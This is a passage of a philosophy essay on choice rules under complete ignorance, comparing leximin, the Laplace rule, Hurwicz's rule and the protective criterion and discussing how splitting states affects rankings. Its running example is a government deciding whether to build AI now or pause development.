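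Ben Larbi and colleagues object to set-based leximin even for choosers who have only sets. They propose that if two options share an outcome, and everything else in the first set is at least as good as everything else in the second, then the first option should rank at least as high. For example, {0, 1, 2, 3} and {0, 2} share the outcome 2. Without it, the larger set contains 0, 1 and 3 and the smaller contains only 0, so the larger set should rank at least as high. Set-based leximin ranks it lower because its second-worst outcome is 1 rather than 2. Together with a standard consistency condition on choices, their proposal allows only rules that depend solely on each option's best and worst outcomes. Under any such rule, Pause with sanctions ties with Pause. That removes the reversal, but the government would still have no reason to impose the sanctions.

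A list of states also allows comparisons that don't depend on counting. Barberà and colleagues grant that the number of states leading to an outcome may come from an arbitrary subdivision, but they note that one can still ask whether one group of states contains another. Pause with inspections is fatal only in S2b, while Pause is fatal in both S2a and S2b. However finely anyone divides these states, the fatal states of Pause with inspections remain a part of the fatal states of Pause. Set-based leximin discards this comparison along with the count. Gustafsson's proof means that it had to give up something, but ranking sanctions below no sanctions is a serious drawback.

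### Two extinctions on one list

Set-based leximin also depends on how outcomes are counted. An analyst may treat "extinct through a rival state" and "extinct through a hidden laboratory" as two outcomes, both at level 0. Pause then has three possible outcomes, and its sorted list is (0, 0, 2). Build's list is still (0, 1). Build ranks higher because its second entry is 1 and Pause's is 0.

The two analysts can now disagree again, this time over how to divide up outcomes instead of states. If Build's extinction could come through an engineered disease or through weapons, and her colleague lists these as separate outcomes, Build becomes (0, 0, 1) and Pause ranks higher once more. State-by-state leximin does not have this problem, because it uses only the level reached in each state, and both kinds of extinction are at level 0.

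Listing outcomes more finely can also raise an option's ranking. Suppose two pause proposals could each end in extinction (0) or in survival with little harm (2). If an advocate of one proposal lists survival under a treaty and survival under a national ban as separate, equally good outcomes, that proposal becomes (0, 2, 2) while the other stays at (0, 2), and the proposal with the longer list ranks higher.

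Pattanaik and Peleg come close to this point when they discuss how to recover the lost information about dominance. They write that one could label the outcome of every option in every state as a different outcome, but that this would raise conceptual problems about how to interpret some of their axioms. With such labels, every option has one entry per state, so set-based leximin becomes state-by-state leximin and is just as sensitive to splitting states.

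Marchant notes that many writers allow no ties between different outcomes, which avoids the difficulty. Ben Larbi and colleagues are among these writers. Barberà and colleagues regard the assumption as fairly innocuous when the number of outcomes is finite. Pattanaik and Peleg's five-axiom theorem allows ties, but they also give a four-axiom version that does not. Without ties, two equally bad extinctions can never appear on the same list. An analyst who thinks of two must either merge them before she applies leximin or rank one below the other. If she ranks extinction through a rival state even slightly below every other kind, leximin favors Build at the first place on the list.

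When no outcomes tie, the Gärdenfors principle implies that adding an outcome worse than everything in a set makes the set worse, which is hard to dispute. When ties are allowed, it also implies that adding a second, equally bad extinction to {0, 2} makes that set worse. Anyone who accepts this version of the principle is therefore committed to counting the ways of going extinct, without any account of what makes them distinct.

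### Averaging over the set

Some theorists think the problem is using extremes to rank sets. Marchant's example against leximin also counts against rules based on the best outcome. It compares {1, 1,000,000} with a set containing 0 and a thousand values just above 900,000. Most people would prefer the second set, since all but one of its values exceed 900,000. But the first set has both the higher minimum and the higher maximum, so maximax (which compares best outcomes), leximax and the two rules that compare one extreme and then the other all rank it higher, as leximin does.

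Gravel, Marchant and Sen (2016) make the same complaint in *Conditional Expected Utility Criteria for Decision Making under Ignorance or Objective Ambiguity*, comparing an option that pays $1 or $1,000,000 with one that pays any whole number of dollars from $0 to $999,999. They add that rules based on extremes leave no room for different attitudes to ignorance, because everyone who prefers more money to less must rank the options in the same way. Their example is weaker than Marchant's because averaging dollars also favours the first option, by $500,000.50 to $499,999.50. This ranking reverses only if each extra dollar matters less to the chooser than the one before.

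The same three researchers proposed an alternative in an earlier paper, *Ranking Completely Uncertain Decisions by the Uniform Expected Utility Criterion*. Their rule works like the Laplace rule, but gives equal probabilities to the outcomes in the set instead of to the states. It loses one advantage of leximin, which needs only an order of outcomes. The new rule's main axiom, Averaging, requires that combining two sets with no outcome in common, one better than the other, give a set ranked between them.

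Let extinction have utility 0, survival with little harm 1, and severe harm a value *s* in between. The average utility of the outcomes in the set is then *s*/2 for Build and 1/2 for Pause, so Pause ranks higher however the states are split. Averaging still gives Pause and Pause with inspections the same rank, because it too uses only the set. Adding sanctions to Pause changes its average from 1/2 to (1 + *s*)/3, which is lower if *s* is below 1/2. If the analyst lists extinction as two outcomes for Pause but one for Build, Pause's average falls to 1/3, and Build ranks higher whenever *s* is above 2/3.

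Marchant's own objection to averaging is of the same kind. He compares {60, 80}, which averages 70, with a set containing 1, 100, 100 − *x* and 100 + *x*. For any small nonzero *x*, the second set has four members and averages 75.25. When *x* is zero, the last three amounts are the same, so the set is {1, 100} and averages 50.5. The ranking therefore depends on whether amounts a fraction of a cent apart count as one outcome or three. His example against leximin has the same weakness, though he does not mention it. If the thousand values just above 900,000 are rounded to a single figure, the second option averages about 450,000 and averaging gives the same ranking as leximin.

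People do not seem to choose by averaging either. Vrijdags and Marchant asked 193 people, mostly students, to choose between containers of 100 tickets, each printed with one of the listed prizes in unknown proportions. In one test the sets were {€30, €23}, {€27, €25} and the four prizes together. Averaging requires the combined set to rank between the other two. The researchers estimate that 73% of participants truly preferred the combined set to both others and that 21% had preferences that fitted the axiom. Agreement was higher in another test, at 54%. These results weaken the claim that sensible people choose by averaging when they have no probabilities, though they do not show how anyone ought to choose.

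The 2016 paper by Gravel and colleagues drops the equal weights. It gives each outcome a utility and a positive weight for plausibility, and ranks options by their weighted average utility. This can solve the problem of the two extinctions. If the weights of "extinct through a rival state" and "extinct through a hidden laboratory" add up to the weight of "extinct", dividing the outcome leaves the average for Pause unchanged. But the chooser has to say how plausible each outcome is compared with the others, and under ignorance they have no basis for doing so.

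## The conflict between ignoring duplicate states and respecting dominance

Set-based leximin does not depend on how the states are divided but violates strong dominance, while state-by-state leximin satisfies strong dominance but depends on the division. Gustafsson proved that no rule can satisfy both invariance to splitting and strong dominance if it also meets three other conditions that most theorists find reasonable.

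### Column duplication as a mark of ignorance

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared several rules for choosing without probabilities by the conditions each meets. His 1954 chapter with the same title includes invariance to splitting as a condition called column duplication, under which adding a copy of a column to the table does not change the ranking of the rows.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz worked on the same problem in a series of short notes in 1951. Pettigrew tells this history in the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. Hurwicz wanted a rule for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities, and he credited his conditions to a paper by Herman Chernoff. Kenneth Arrow seems to have helped him tidy up the main theorem, which they published together in 1972 in a volume honouring the economist G. L. S. Shackle.

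In the introduction to a reprint of *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) take complete ignorance to mean that the chooser has no information that gives any state "a distinguished position", and that the theory does not presuppose a fixed list of states. They contrast this with the theories of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, whose axioms imply that the chooser has probabilities. In those theories, they say, the only way to express complete ignorance is to make all the states equally probable.

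Invariance to splitting fits this idea of ignorance well. If dividing S2 can move Build above Pause, then two columns count for more than one did, and only someone with a view about how much each column should count could accept that. Sinn, by contrast, shows that two of the axioms behind expected utility already force a chooser with no information about the states to act as if they were equally probable. But he assumes that the chooser knows the possible states, an assumption that Arrow and Hurwicz drop.

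In theorems that Maskin restates, Milnor considered a condition called column linearity, under which giving every option the same bonus in one state leaves the ranking unchanged. Maximin violates it. Maximin ranks an option with utilities (1, 1) above one with (0, 2), but if both options gain one unit in the first state, they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), which tie. The Laplace rule is the only rule that satisfies column linearity, produces an ordering, ignores the labels of the states and ranks an option higher if it is better in every state. If we replace column linearity with column duplication and two technical conditions, the only rules left are those that Hurwicz proposed.

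### Rules that use only the best and worst outcomes

Hurwicz's rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst utilities. The chooser picks the weights once and uses them for every option. Maximin is the special case in which the worst utility gets all the weight.

The theorem he published with Arrow covers a wider family of rules and has four conditions. The rule must produce an ordering that does not depend on which options are available. It must ignore the labels of the states. If an option is among the best, any option at least as good in every state must also be among the best. Deleting duplicate states must not change the ranking. As Maskin states the result, a rule meets these conditions only if it ranks options by their best and worst outcomes alone, and never ranks an option below another whose best and worst outcomes are both no better.

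Pettigrew gives a short proof, shown here for three states with the levels of the base table. Compare (0, 0, 2) with (2, 2, 0). Each option has the same level in the first two states, so we can merge those states, which leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0). These differ only in which state has which level, so they tie, and the original options must tie too. Rearranging (2, 2, 0) gives (0, 2, 2), so (0, 0, 2) ties with (0, 2, 2). Any option between them, such as (0, 1, 2), is at least as good as (0, 0, 2) in every state and no better than (0, 2, 2) in any, so it ties with both.

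These are the three lists for Pause, Pause with sanctions and Pause with inspections. Under the four conditions, a government therefore has no reason to prefer a pause that fails in one way to one that fails in two. Pettigrew finds it remarkable that such weak and plausible conditions restrict the choice of rule so strongly.

Still, the conditions imply that no rule in the family ranks Build above Pause, however the columns are split or merged. This is because both options have extinction as their worst outcome, and Pause's best outcome is better than Build's. Maximin ties them, and Hurwicz's rule ranks Pause higher if it gives the best outcome any weight.

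Milnor reached maximin by adding convexity, the condition that if two options are both best, an option halfway between them in every state is also best. The options (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) tie. If severe harm lies halfway between extinction and little harm, the option halfway between them is (0, 1, 1), which must be as good as either. Its best outcome is worse than theirs, so the ranking cannot depend on best outcomes.

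### Gustafsson's five premises

Gustafsson started from a list in *Rational Decisions*, a book by Binmore, who had taken the conditions from Milnor and considered them indispensable for decisions under ignorance. The list includes the weak principle that an option ranks higher if it is better in every state. Gustafsson replaced this with strong dominance, and the resulting five premises are:

- Invariance to splitting: replacing a state with two duplicates never changes the ranking.
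- Symmetry between two states: suppose only two options are available, and swapping the outcomes of two states would turn one option into the other. If the chooser thinks neither state more probable than the other, the options tie.
- Independence from added options: adding another option to the table does not change how two existing options rank against each other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
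- Strong dominance: an option at least as good in every state and better in one ranks higher.

The proof starts with two options and two states.

| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 |

Swapping the two states turns X into Y, so by symmetry they tie. Now we split S2 into duplicates.

| | S1 | S2a | S2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |

By invariance to splitting, X and Y still tie. Next we add an option, Z.

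| | S1 | S2a | S2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

S2a and S2b are no longer duplicates, because Z has different outcomes in them, but independence from added options guarantees that X and Y still tie. If we remove X, Y and Z tie by symmetry, because swapping S1 and S2b turns Y, which is (1, 2, 2), into Z, which is (2, 2, 1). They still tie when X returns, again by independence from added options. Since X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, X ties with Z by transitivity. But Z is better than X in S2a and equally good in the other two states, so strong dominance ranks Z above X, which makes the five premises inconsistent.

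If 1 stands for extinction and 2 for survival with little harm, X is Pause, Y is a version of Build that would do little harm in S2, and Z is Pause with inspections.

Pettigrew independently found the same conflict by adding strong dominance to Hurwicz's conditions. His version has one fewer premise because he uses a single ranking of all possible options, whether or not they are available. Using a single ranking builds in independence from added options, which is an explicit premise in Gustafsson's version.

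### What each rule gives up

No rule can satisfy all five premises, so each of the well-known rules violates at least one. Gustafsson lists the violations in a note, and his tables show how most of them arise. One of these rules is minimax regret, which Savage discussed in 1951. It picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret in a state is the gap between its utility and the highest utility that any available option has in that state.

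| Rule | Premise it violates | What happens in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Invariance to splitting | X and Y tie with two states, and Y ranks higher with three |
| Laplace rule | Invariance to splitting | X and Y both average 1.5 with two states, but 1.33 and 1.67 with three |
| Maximin | Strong dominance | All three options have 1 as their worst outcome, so they tie |
| Hurwicz's rule | Strong dominance | All three options also have 2 as their best outcome, so they tie |
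| Minimax regret | Strong dominance and independence from added options | Z beats X when they are the only options, but they tie when Y is available |
| Protective criterion | Transitivity | X ties with Y and Y with Z, but Z beats X |

With only X and Z available, Z has no regret in any state and X has a regret of 1 in S2a. Adding Y raises the best available outcome in S2b to 2, which gives both X and Z a regret of 1 there. Their largest regrets are now equal, even though neither option has changed. The protective criterion ranks Z above X because it ignores S1 and S2b, where X and Z have equally good outcomes.

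### Dropping invariance or dropping dominance

Gustafsson set out to answer Binmore's complaint about the Laplace rule and duplicated states, which he cites alongside a 1974 reply to critics by the philosopher John Rawls. He argues that the objection "proves too much" because it would also rule out every other rule that meets the remaining four premises. Since he finds those four plausible, he concludes that every plausible rule depends on how the states are divided.

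The theorem alone does not establish this, because it proves that one of the five premises is false without identifying which. Binmore could take it as a proof that strong dominance is too strong for people who are completely ignorant. In a later paper he offers a rule that builds on Hurwicz's, arguing that the only rational weights are equal ones for the best and worst outcomes. Rawls, who used maximin to choose principles of justice, is in a similar position, since maximin also ignores duplicates. A defender of leximin cannot make Binmore's complaint against the Laplace rule, because leximin does not ignore duplicates either.

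On Binmore's view, Pause and Pause with inspections tie. He might say that this is harmless, since an indifferent government is free to choose the inspections. But suppose the inspections cost a little money, so that surviving with them is very slightly worse than surviving without them. Hurwicz's rule with any weight on the best outcome then ranks Pause above Pause with inspections. The government would turn down a measure that stops one of two fatal projects, however little it cost. Maximin still ranks the two options equally. Leximin ranks Pause with inspections higher because it leaves one fatal state instead of two. This example seems to me a stronger reason to keep strong dominance than the abstract point about advantages without disadvantages.

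Pettigrew sides with Gustafsson. He likes Hurwicz's approach and wants a rule of this kind for use in epistemology, to choose one's first degrees of belief before any evidence comes in. He now thinks that looking only at the best and worst outcomes is too restrictive. Jonathan, a commenter on his post, drew a harsher conclusion from the theorem, that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the outcomes in the middle and so have no adequate rule.

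In a second post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, Pettigrew gives weight to the middle outcomes anyway. He sorts an option's utilities from worst to best, as leximin does, and assigns a weight to each position. The weights add up to 1, and an option's score is the weighted sum of its utilities. Equal weights give the Laplace rule, and putting all the weight on the worst outcome gives maximin. If every weight is positive, improving any outcome raises the score, so the rule satisfies strong dominance.

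Such a rule must violate invariance to splitting, but how badly depends on the weights. Let extinction have utility 0, survival with little harm 1, and severe harm a value *s* in between. With two states, Pause ranks above Build whenever the best place has any weight. After S2 splits into two, Build is (0, *s*, *s*) and Pause is (0, 0, 1), and Build overtakes Pause if *s* is high enough:

| Weights from worst to best | Build ranks higher after the split if *s* is above |
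|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 0.45, 0.1, 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | no value below 1 |

The more weight the middle place has relative to the best one, the more easily the split reverses the ranking. Leximin behaves like a rule whose weights fall off extremely steeply, so any *s* above zero is enough to cause a reversal. Giving the middle place no weight prevents the reversal but violates strong dominance, so a chooser who wants to keep strong dominance can make reversals harder but not impossible. The rule also needs a separate list of weights for each number of states, and nothing in it connects the two weights for a two-state table with the three for a three-state table.

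Pettigrew derives his rule from conditions that are stronger than he intends. One of them, Summation, requires that if *a* ties with *b*, and *c* ties with *d*, then *a* + *c* ties with *b* + *d*. Any rule that weights outcomes by their place in a sorted list ties (0, 1) with (1, 0). If we add (0, 1) to both, Summation implies that (0, 2) ties with (1, 1), which is true only if the two weights are equal. So the conditions as he states them allow only the Laplace rule. This is easy to fix by restricting Summation to options whose outcomes are in the same order across the states. His proof only adds such options, and the restricted condition allows unequal weights.

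### Letting the ranking depend on the available options

Another candidate for rejection is independence from added options, the plausible condition that whether Build is better than Pause should not depend on what other options are available. Klaus Nehring rejects it in *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance* (2000). He represents a chooser's beliefs as a set of probability distributions, any of which she considers acceptable, and treats complete ignorance as the limiting case. The best choice is then a compromise, which can be thought of as the agreement in a bargaining game whose players correspond to the acceptable distributions. What counts as a fair agreement depends on everything the players could have had.

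This kind of agreement is called the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and it gives each player the same proportion of the most she could have gained. In the base table, a player who is certain of S1 wants Pause, and a player who is certain of S2 wants Build. If the government can toss a coin, a fair toss gives each of them half of what she wants. Splitting S2 adds a second player who wants Build, but her demands are the same as the first's, so the agreement does not change. A compromise can therefore ignore duplicate states, though many people will dislike settling a question about extinction with a coin toss.

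In a later paper, Nehring argues that rational choice without clear probabilities should aim at robustness, and that robust choices can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions because they depend on context.

Dropping independence from added options removes the contradiction. One rule that shows this first merges all states that are duplicates for the available options and then applies leximin. It ignores splits, and it inherits transitivity and strong dominance from leximin. It also respects symmetry, because swapping two states in a table with two options only swaps the rows. But its rankings can change for bad reasons. Suppose someone proposes a joint project with the foreign government. The project would be fatal in S1, as would any AI built now. It would also be fatal in S2a, because a government reckless enough to evade a pause would ruin the project's safeguards.

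| | S1 | S2a | S2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pause | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint project | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the joint project, S2a and S2b are duplicates, so the rule merges them and ranks Pause above Build. Once the joint project is added, they are no longer duplicates, and Build ranks first. The government would switch from pausing to building because someone offered it an option that is never better than Build and sometimes worse. Gustafsson mentions dividing states by the available options but rejects the idea because it violates independence from added options.

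The chooser could depart less from independence by finding the options with the highest Hurwicz score and then discarding any that another available option dominates. Splitting states affects neither step, and she never picks a dominated option. With only X and Y available, she may choose either. If Z is added, she may choose Y or Z but no longer X, because Z dominates X.

Maskin lists two properties that together make up the usual consistency requirement. The first is that an option chosen from a long list must also be chosen from any shorter list that contains it. The second is that if two options are both chosen from a short list, then either both or neither are chosen when the list is lengthened. The two-step rule satisfies the first property but violates the second. Because it satisfies the first, an option it rejects stays rejected when the list grows, so adding the joint project could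 not make someone who follows the rule switch to Build. Violating the second property looks reasonable here, since Z is a reason to drop X but not Y. Gustafsson's claim that all plausible rules depend on the division is therefore too strong, unless the second property is indispensable.

The two-step rule has two problems, however. A government that has Pause with inspections might swap it for Y, which it regards as equally good, and then swap Y for plain Pause. Unless it remembered its earlier options, it would end up with a worse version of what it had at the start. The rule also handles only improvements that have no downside. If inspections have even a small downside, they no longer dominate the plain pause, and the plain pause again gets the higher Hurwicz score. Relaxing independence in this way is a smaller sacrifice than giving up strong dominance, but it does not cure the indifference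 to middle outcomes that made Hurwicz's rule unattractive.

The proof also assumes that X and Y are exactly equally good, but the chooser might be unable to rank them. She could then rank Z above X and leave both unranked against Y without violating transitivity. Gustafsson replies in a note that there is no rational basis for leaving X and Y unranked, because every advantage of X matches an equal advantage of Y. I find this less convincing under ignorance. If X and Y were exactly equal, improving Y by a penny in S2 should make Y better than X, and someone with no idea whether S1 or S2 obtains could reasonably deny that it does. Gustafsson could instead add completeness, the requirement that any two options be comparable, which Binmore also considers indispensable. Without completeness, the other premises can all hold if X and Y are unranked, but the chooser may then have no ranking of Build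 and Pause.

### Leximin and its rivals

The theorem gives leximin a partial defence against the objection that its rankings depend on how states are divided. The Laplace rule and Pettigrew's rule with all weights above zero have the same dependence, and the rules that avoid it have other faults. A critic who rejects leximin for this reason alone should say which of the other four premises she would give up.

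Gustafsson writes that his result does not solve the problem of arbitrary divisions. Some rules that depend on the division are also more sensitive to it than others. A split reverses leximin's ranking of Build and Pause more easily than the Laplace rule's. If one analyst splits S2 and a colleague splits S1, leximin still gives them opposite advice, and learning that other rules have the same problem gives neither of them a reason to concede.

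## Rankings that hold however states are split

Analysts who divide the states differently still agree on how leximin ranks some pairs of options. If a change to the pause removes one way it could fail and makes no outcome worse, leximin ranks the changed pause higher however the states are divided. The protective criterion, a rule from the economics literature, identifies exactly the leximin rankings that hold under every division.

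### The protective criterion

Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, gave axioms for each of the three rules in their title. The third grew out of earlier work on voting, in which a voter reports her preferences in whatever way best protects her from the worst eventuality. Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen (1996), in *Protective behaviour in games*, define it level by level:

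1. Find each option's worst level. If these differ, the option with the better one ranks higher.
2. If they are the same, compare the sets of states in which the two options reach that level. If one set lies strictly inside the other, the option with the smaller set ranks higher. If each set has a state that the other lacks, neither option ranks above the other.
3. If the sets are identical, go on to the next-worst level and repeat.

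State-by-state leximin follows the same steps but compares the number of states at each level instead of the sets of states. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues observe that counting treats the possibilities as equally likely, which the protective criterion does not do.

A shorter way to apply the criterion is to drop the states in which the two options do equally well and compare their worst outcomes in the rest. Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, give both versions under the name DiscriMin. The two versions agree. Call a state discriminating if the options reach different levels in it, and let *m* be the lowest level that either option reaches in such a state. Below *m* the options match everywhere, so the step-by-step comparison moves past those levels. If only Y reaches *m* in a discriminating state, then Y is at *m* wherever X is and in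 at least one more state, so X ranks higher on both versions. If both options reach *m* in discriminating states, each is at *m* in some state where the other is not, and neither ranks higher.

In a small example, F gives up some quality in one state to avoid a disaster in another:

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Maximin ranks F and G equally because the worst level of each is 0. The protective criterion ignores R1, where F and G give the same level. In the other two states, F's worst level is 1 and G's is 0, so the criterion ranks F higher, even though G is better in R2.

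The comparisons among Gustafsson's options X (2, 1, 1), Y (1, 2, 2) and Z (2, 2, 1) show how the criterion comes to violate transitivity:

| Pair | States dropped | Worst levels in the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | none | 1 and 1 | neither |
| Y and Z | S2a | 1 and 1 | neither |
| Z and X | S1 and S2b | 2 and 1 | Z |

Fortemps and Pirlot show the same pattern with only two states. Their options, written as the level of the outcome in each state, are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The second ties with both of the others, but the first ranks above the third.

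### Three criteria that ignore splitting

Splitting a state replaces it with its parts in every set that contained it, so it never changes whether one set lies inside another. The protective criterion therefore satisfies invariance to splitting. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, list invariance to splitting as a condition that leximin violates, but not as one that the protective criterion violates.

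Congar and Maniquet (2010), in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, proved that very few criteria satisfy invariance to splitting along with a strong version of dominance, Savage's independence, scale invariance and quasi-transitivity. Savage's independence, in its usual form, requires that states in which two options do equally well have no effect on their ranking. Scale invariance concerns the units used to measure outcomes. Quasi-transitivity requires strict preferences to be transitive but allows ties to behave as they do with X, Y and Z.

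Only three criteria meet all five conditions. The first is the protective criterion. The second, which Congar and Maniquet call hazardous, mirrors it by comparing the best outcomes in the discriminating states instead of the worst. The third, their neutral criterion, ranks one option above another only if the protective and hazardous criteria both do. In the base table, the protective criterion ranks neither Build nor Pause higher, so the neutral criterion doesn't either. The hazardous criterion favours Pause, because its best level is 2 and Build's is 1.

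Congar and Maniquet's result resembles Maskin's. Without weak pessimism, Maskin's conditions leave only leximin, which is cautious, and leximax, which is optimistic. Congar and Maniquet add invariance to splitting and drop the requirement that ties be transitive, which leaves a cautious rule, an optimistic rule and a neutral rule between them. None of their five conditions favours caution, whereas Barberà and Jackson's axioms do because they include convexity. Naeve (2000), in *Maximax, leximax, and the demanding criterion*, replaced convexity with concavity, which amounts to assuming a chooser who loves risk.

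### What survives every split

The protective criterion ranks X above Y exactly when leximin ranks X above Y however the states are split, including when they are not split. This follows because leximin compares two options at the lowest level that they reach in different numbers of states, and favours the one that reaches it in fewer.

Suppose first that the protective criterion ranks X above Y, and let *m* be Y's worst level in the discriminating states. X is above *m* in all of those states. However the states are split, each part keeps the levels that X and Y had in the original state. X and Y therefore reach each level below *m* in the same number of states. Y is at *m* in every state where X is, and in at least one more, so leximin ranks X higher.

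For the other direction, suppose that the protective criterion does not rank X above Y. There are three possibilities:

- The options match in every state. Leximin then ties them under every split.
- The protective criterion ranks Y above X. By the argument just given, leximin does so under every split.
- Both options have the same worst level, *m*, in the discriminating states. Let X reach it in *p* of them and Y in *q*, where *p* and *q* are at least 1. No state belongs to both groups, since the options would match there. Split one of X's *p* states into *q* + 1 parts. X now has *p* + *q* discriminating states at *m* and Y still has *q*, so leximin ranks Y higher.

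In each of these cases, leximin fails to rank X above Y under at least one split, which completes the proof. Fortemps and Pirlot, and Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues, state part of the first half, namely that for a fixed list of states, every protective preference is also a leximin preference.

In the last case, splitting one of Y's states instead would make leximin rank X above Y. So whenever two options differ somewhere and the protective criterion ranks neither above the other, an analyst can make leximin rank either one higher by choosing what to split.

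The proof also shows why the protective criterion's strict preferences are transitive even though its ties are not. If the criterion ranks X above Y and Y above Z, leximin does too on every list of states. Leximin is transitive, so it ranks X above Z on every list, and the criterion must therefore rank X above Z.

Far fewer rankings hold under every split with the Laplace rule than with leximin. If Y does better than X in even one state, splitting that state enough times will raise Y's average above X's. The only Laplace rankings that hold under every split are therefore those that already follow from strong dominance. Leximin's ranking of F above G also holds, because no number of splits of R2 can make up for G's extra state at level 0.

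### Build and Pause again

In the base table, only Build is fatal in S1 and only Pause is fatal in S2. The options' outcomes differ in both states, and each option's worst level is 0, so neither ranks higher under the protective criterion. Any leximin ranking of Build and Pause therefore depends on the chosen division of states. Adding the state in which both options are fatal and the state in which both are survivable would not change this, because S1 and S2 would remain.

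Removing S1 or S2 would make the ranking the same under every split. If someone is convinced that any AI a rival could build during a pause would be exactly as deadly as one built now, S2 is impossible for her. Pause is then fatal only where Build is fatal too, so it ranks higher however the states are split. Someone convinced that a pause would never hold must remove S1 instead, and Build then always ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on whether there are states in which one option is fatal and the other is not, which is a question about AI and rivals that can't be answered by counting columns.

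Comparisons between different kinds of pause are more promising. As before, inspections stop the foreign government's project in S2a but not the hidden laboratory in S2b. Harsh inspections do the same but also cause severe harm in every state where humanity survives.

| | S1 | S2a | S2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pause | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause with inspections | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pause with harsh inspections | 1 | 1 | 0 |

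Pause with inspections ranks higher than Pause because the two differ only in S2a, where Pause with inspections reaches 2 and Pause reaches 0. If an analyst divides S2a into *b* parts and S2b into *c*, Pause has *b* + *c* fatal states and Pause with inspections has *c*, so the ranking holds for any *b* and *c*. For example, splitting S2b into a thousand states for different hidden laboratories gives both options a thousand fatal states there.

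Harsh inspections also rank above the plain pause under every split, because their worst level across S1 and S2a is 1 and the plain pause's is 0. Strong dominance does not give this ranking, since the plain pause is better in S1. A ranking that holds under every split can still be bad, because the government may be accepting severe harm in almost every state to avoid an unlikely danger, as in the 100-state comparison of A and B.

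Adding a state to the list can also undo such rankings. Suppose someone points out a state, S3, in which inspections provoke a war that ends in extinction, while a plain pause would have been harmless. Pause with inspections is now fatal in S3 and Pause is fatal in S2a, so the protective criterion no longer ranks either above the other, however far-fetched S3 may be. When a real policy prevents one disaster, someone can usually imagine a way for it to cause another. The criterion may therefore produce clear rankings mainly when the chooser has good reason to rule states out.

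### Tossing a weighted coin

Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues show that leximin's best choice does not depend on how states are split if the chooser may randomise and values a random choice in each state by its average payoff. In one of their examples, two options pay (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) in three states, the first and third of which are duplicates. Leximin ranks the second option higher because it has only one 1, while the protective criterion ranks neither higher. Choosing each option with probability 1/2 gives an average of 1.5 in every state, and both rules rank this highest.

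When two options are tied under the protective criterion, a mixture of them beats both, because each does better than the other in some state where the other is at its worst. This fact can be used to prove that leximin and the protective criterion have the same best random choices in every finite game. Splitting states does not affect the protective criterion, so it cannot affect leximin's best random choices either.

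The result is less helpful for Build and Pause than it sounds. With the same utilities as before (0, *s* and 1), a government that pauses with probability *p* averages *p* in S1 and (1 − *p*)*s* in S2. The lower average is highest when the two are equal, which makes *p* equal to *s*/(1 + *s*). For *s* = 1/2, the government should pause with probability 1/3 and build with probability 2/3. The closer severe harm is to being as bad as extinction, the more likely the government should be to build, even though building leads to severe harm. If the two were exactly as bad, the advice would jump to pausing for certain.

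The calculation also needs distances between levels, which leximin was supposed to do without. A chooser who cares about final outcomes could treat the result of the coin toss as part of the state. The random choice is then fatal in some states where Build is not and in some where Pause is not, and it ranks equally with both.

### Indifference or silence

When the protective criterion ranks neither of two options higher, one can treat them as equally good or leave them unranked. Fortemps and Pirlot define a complete relation, in which such options tie. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues note that their version may leave some pairs unranked. The strict rankings are the same either way.

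If two options are equally good, adding a penny to one should make it better than the other. A similar test counts against calling Build and Pause equally good. Suppose engineers make an AI built now safer in S2, so that Build reaches 2 there instead of 1. Build is now (0, 2) and Pause is still (2, 0), but the criterion still ranks neither higher, which is what happens when someone cannot compare two options. The proof about splitting also suggests that such options are not equal. When the criterion ranks neither option higher and they differ in some state, leximin gives different answers for different lists of states. Two analysts using different lists may disagree about which option is better, but that does not show that the options are equal.

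The failure of transitivity is also less troubling if "level" means that the options are unranked. Pause with inspections is level with Build, and Build is level with Pause, but Pause with inspections beats Pause. This is hard to accept if "level" means tied, because it allows the same losing swaps as the two-step rule. Gaps in a ranking, however, often produce this pattern. Someone may have no idea whether she would prefer a holiday in Norway or Egypt, and still prefer Norway with a free dinner to Norway without one. She too must remember what she has turned down to avoid losing swaps.

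The criterion leaves some pairs of options unranked, and the government still has to choose. But the criterion does narrow the choice. Of the four options in the last table, it eliminates Pause and Pause with harsh inspections, because it ranks Pause with inspections above both. Build and Pause with inspections remain. With a finite number of options, at least one always remains, because the strict rankings are transitive and cannot form a cycle.

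Gustafsson's symmetry premise would provide a ranking of Build and Pause, which are otherwise unranked. It makes Build tie with the option that swaps Build's outcomes between the two states, bringing severe harm in S1 and extinction in S2. Pause is better than this swapped option in S1 and equally bad in S2, so it ranks above the swapped option and, by transitivity, above Build.

This argument is valid, but it depends on S1 and S2 being interchangeable. Once S2 is split into S2a and S2b, the same reasoning depends on S1 being interchangeable with each half of S2. A chooser with a reason to match S1 with the whole of S2, or with S2a alone, could use the argument to rank Build and Pause. Without such a reason, she does better to treat them as unranked.

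## Proposals for a correct division into states

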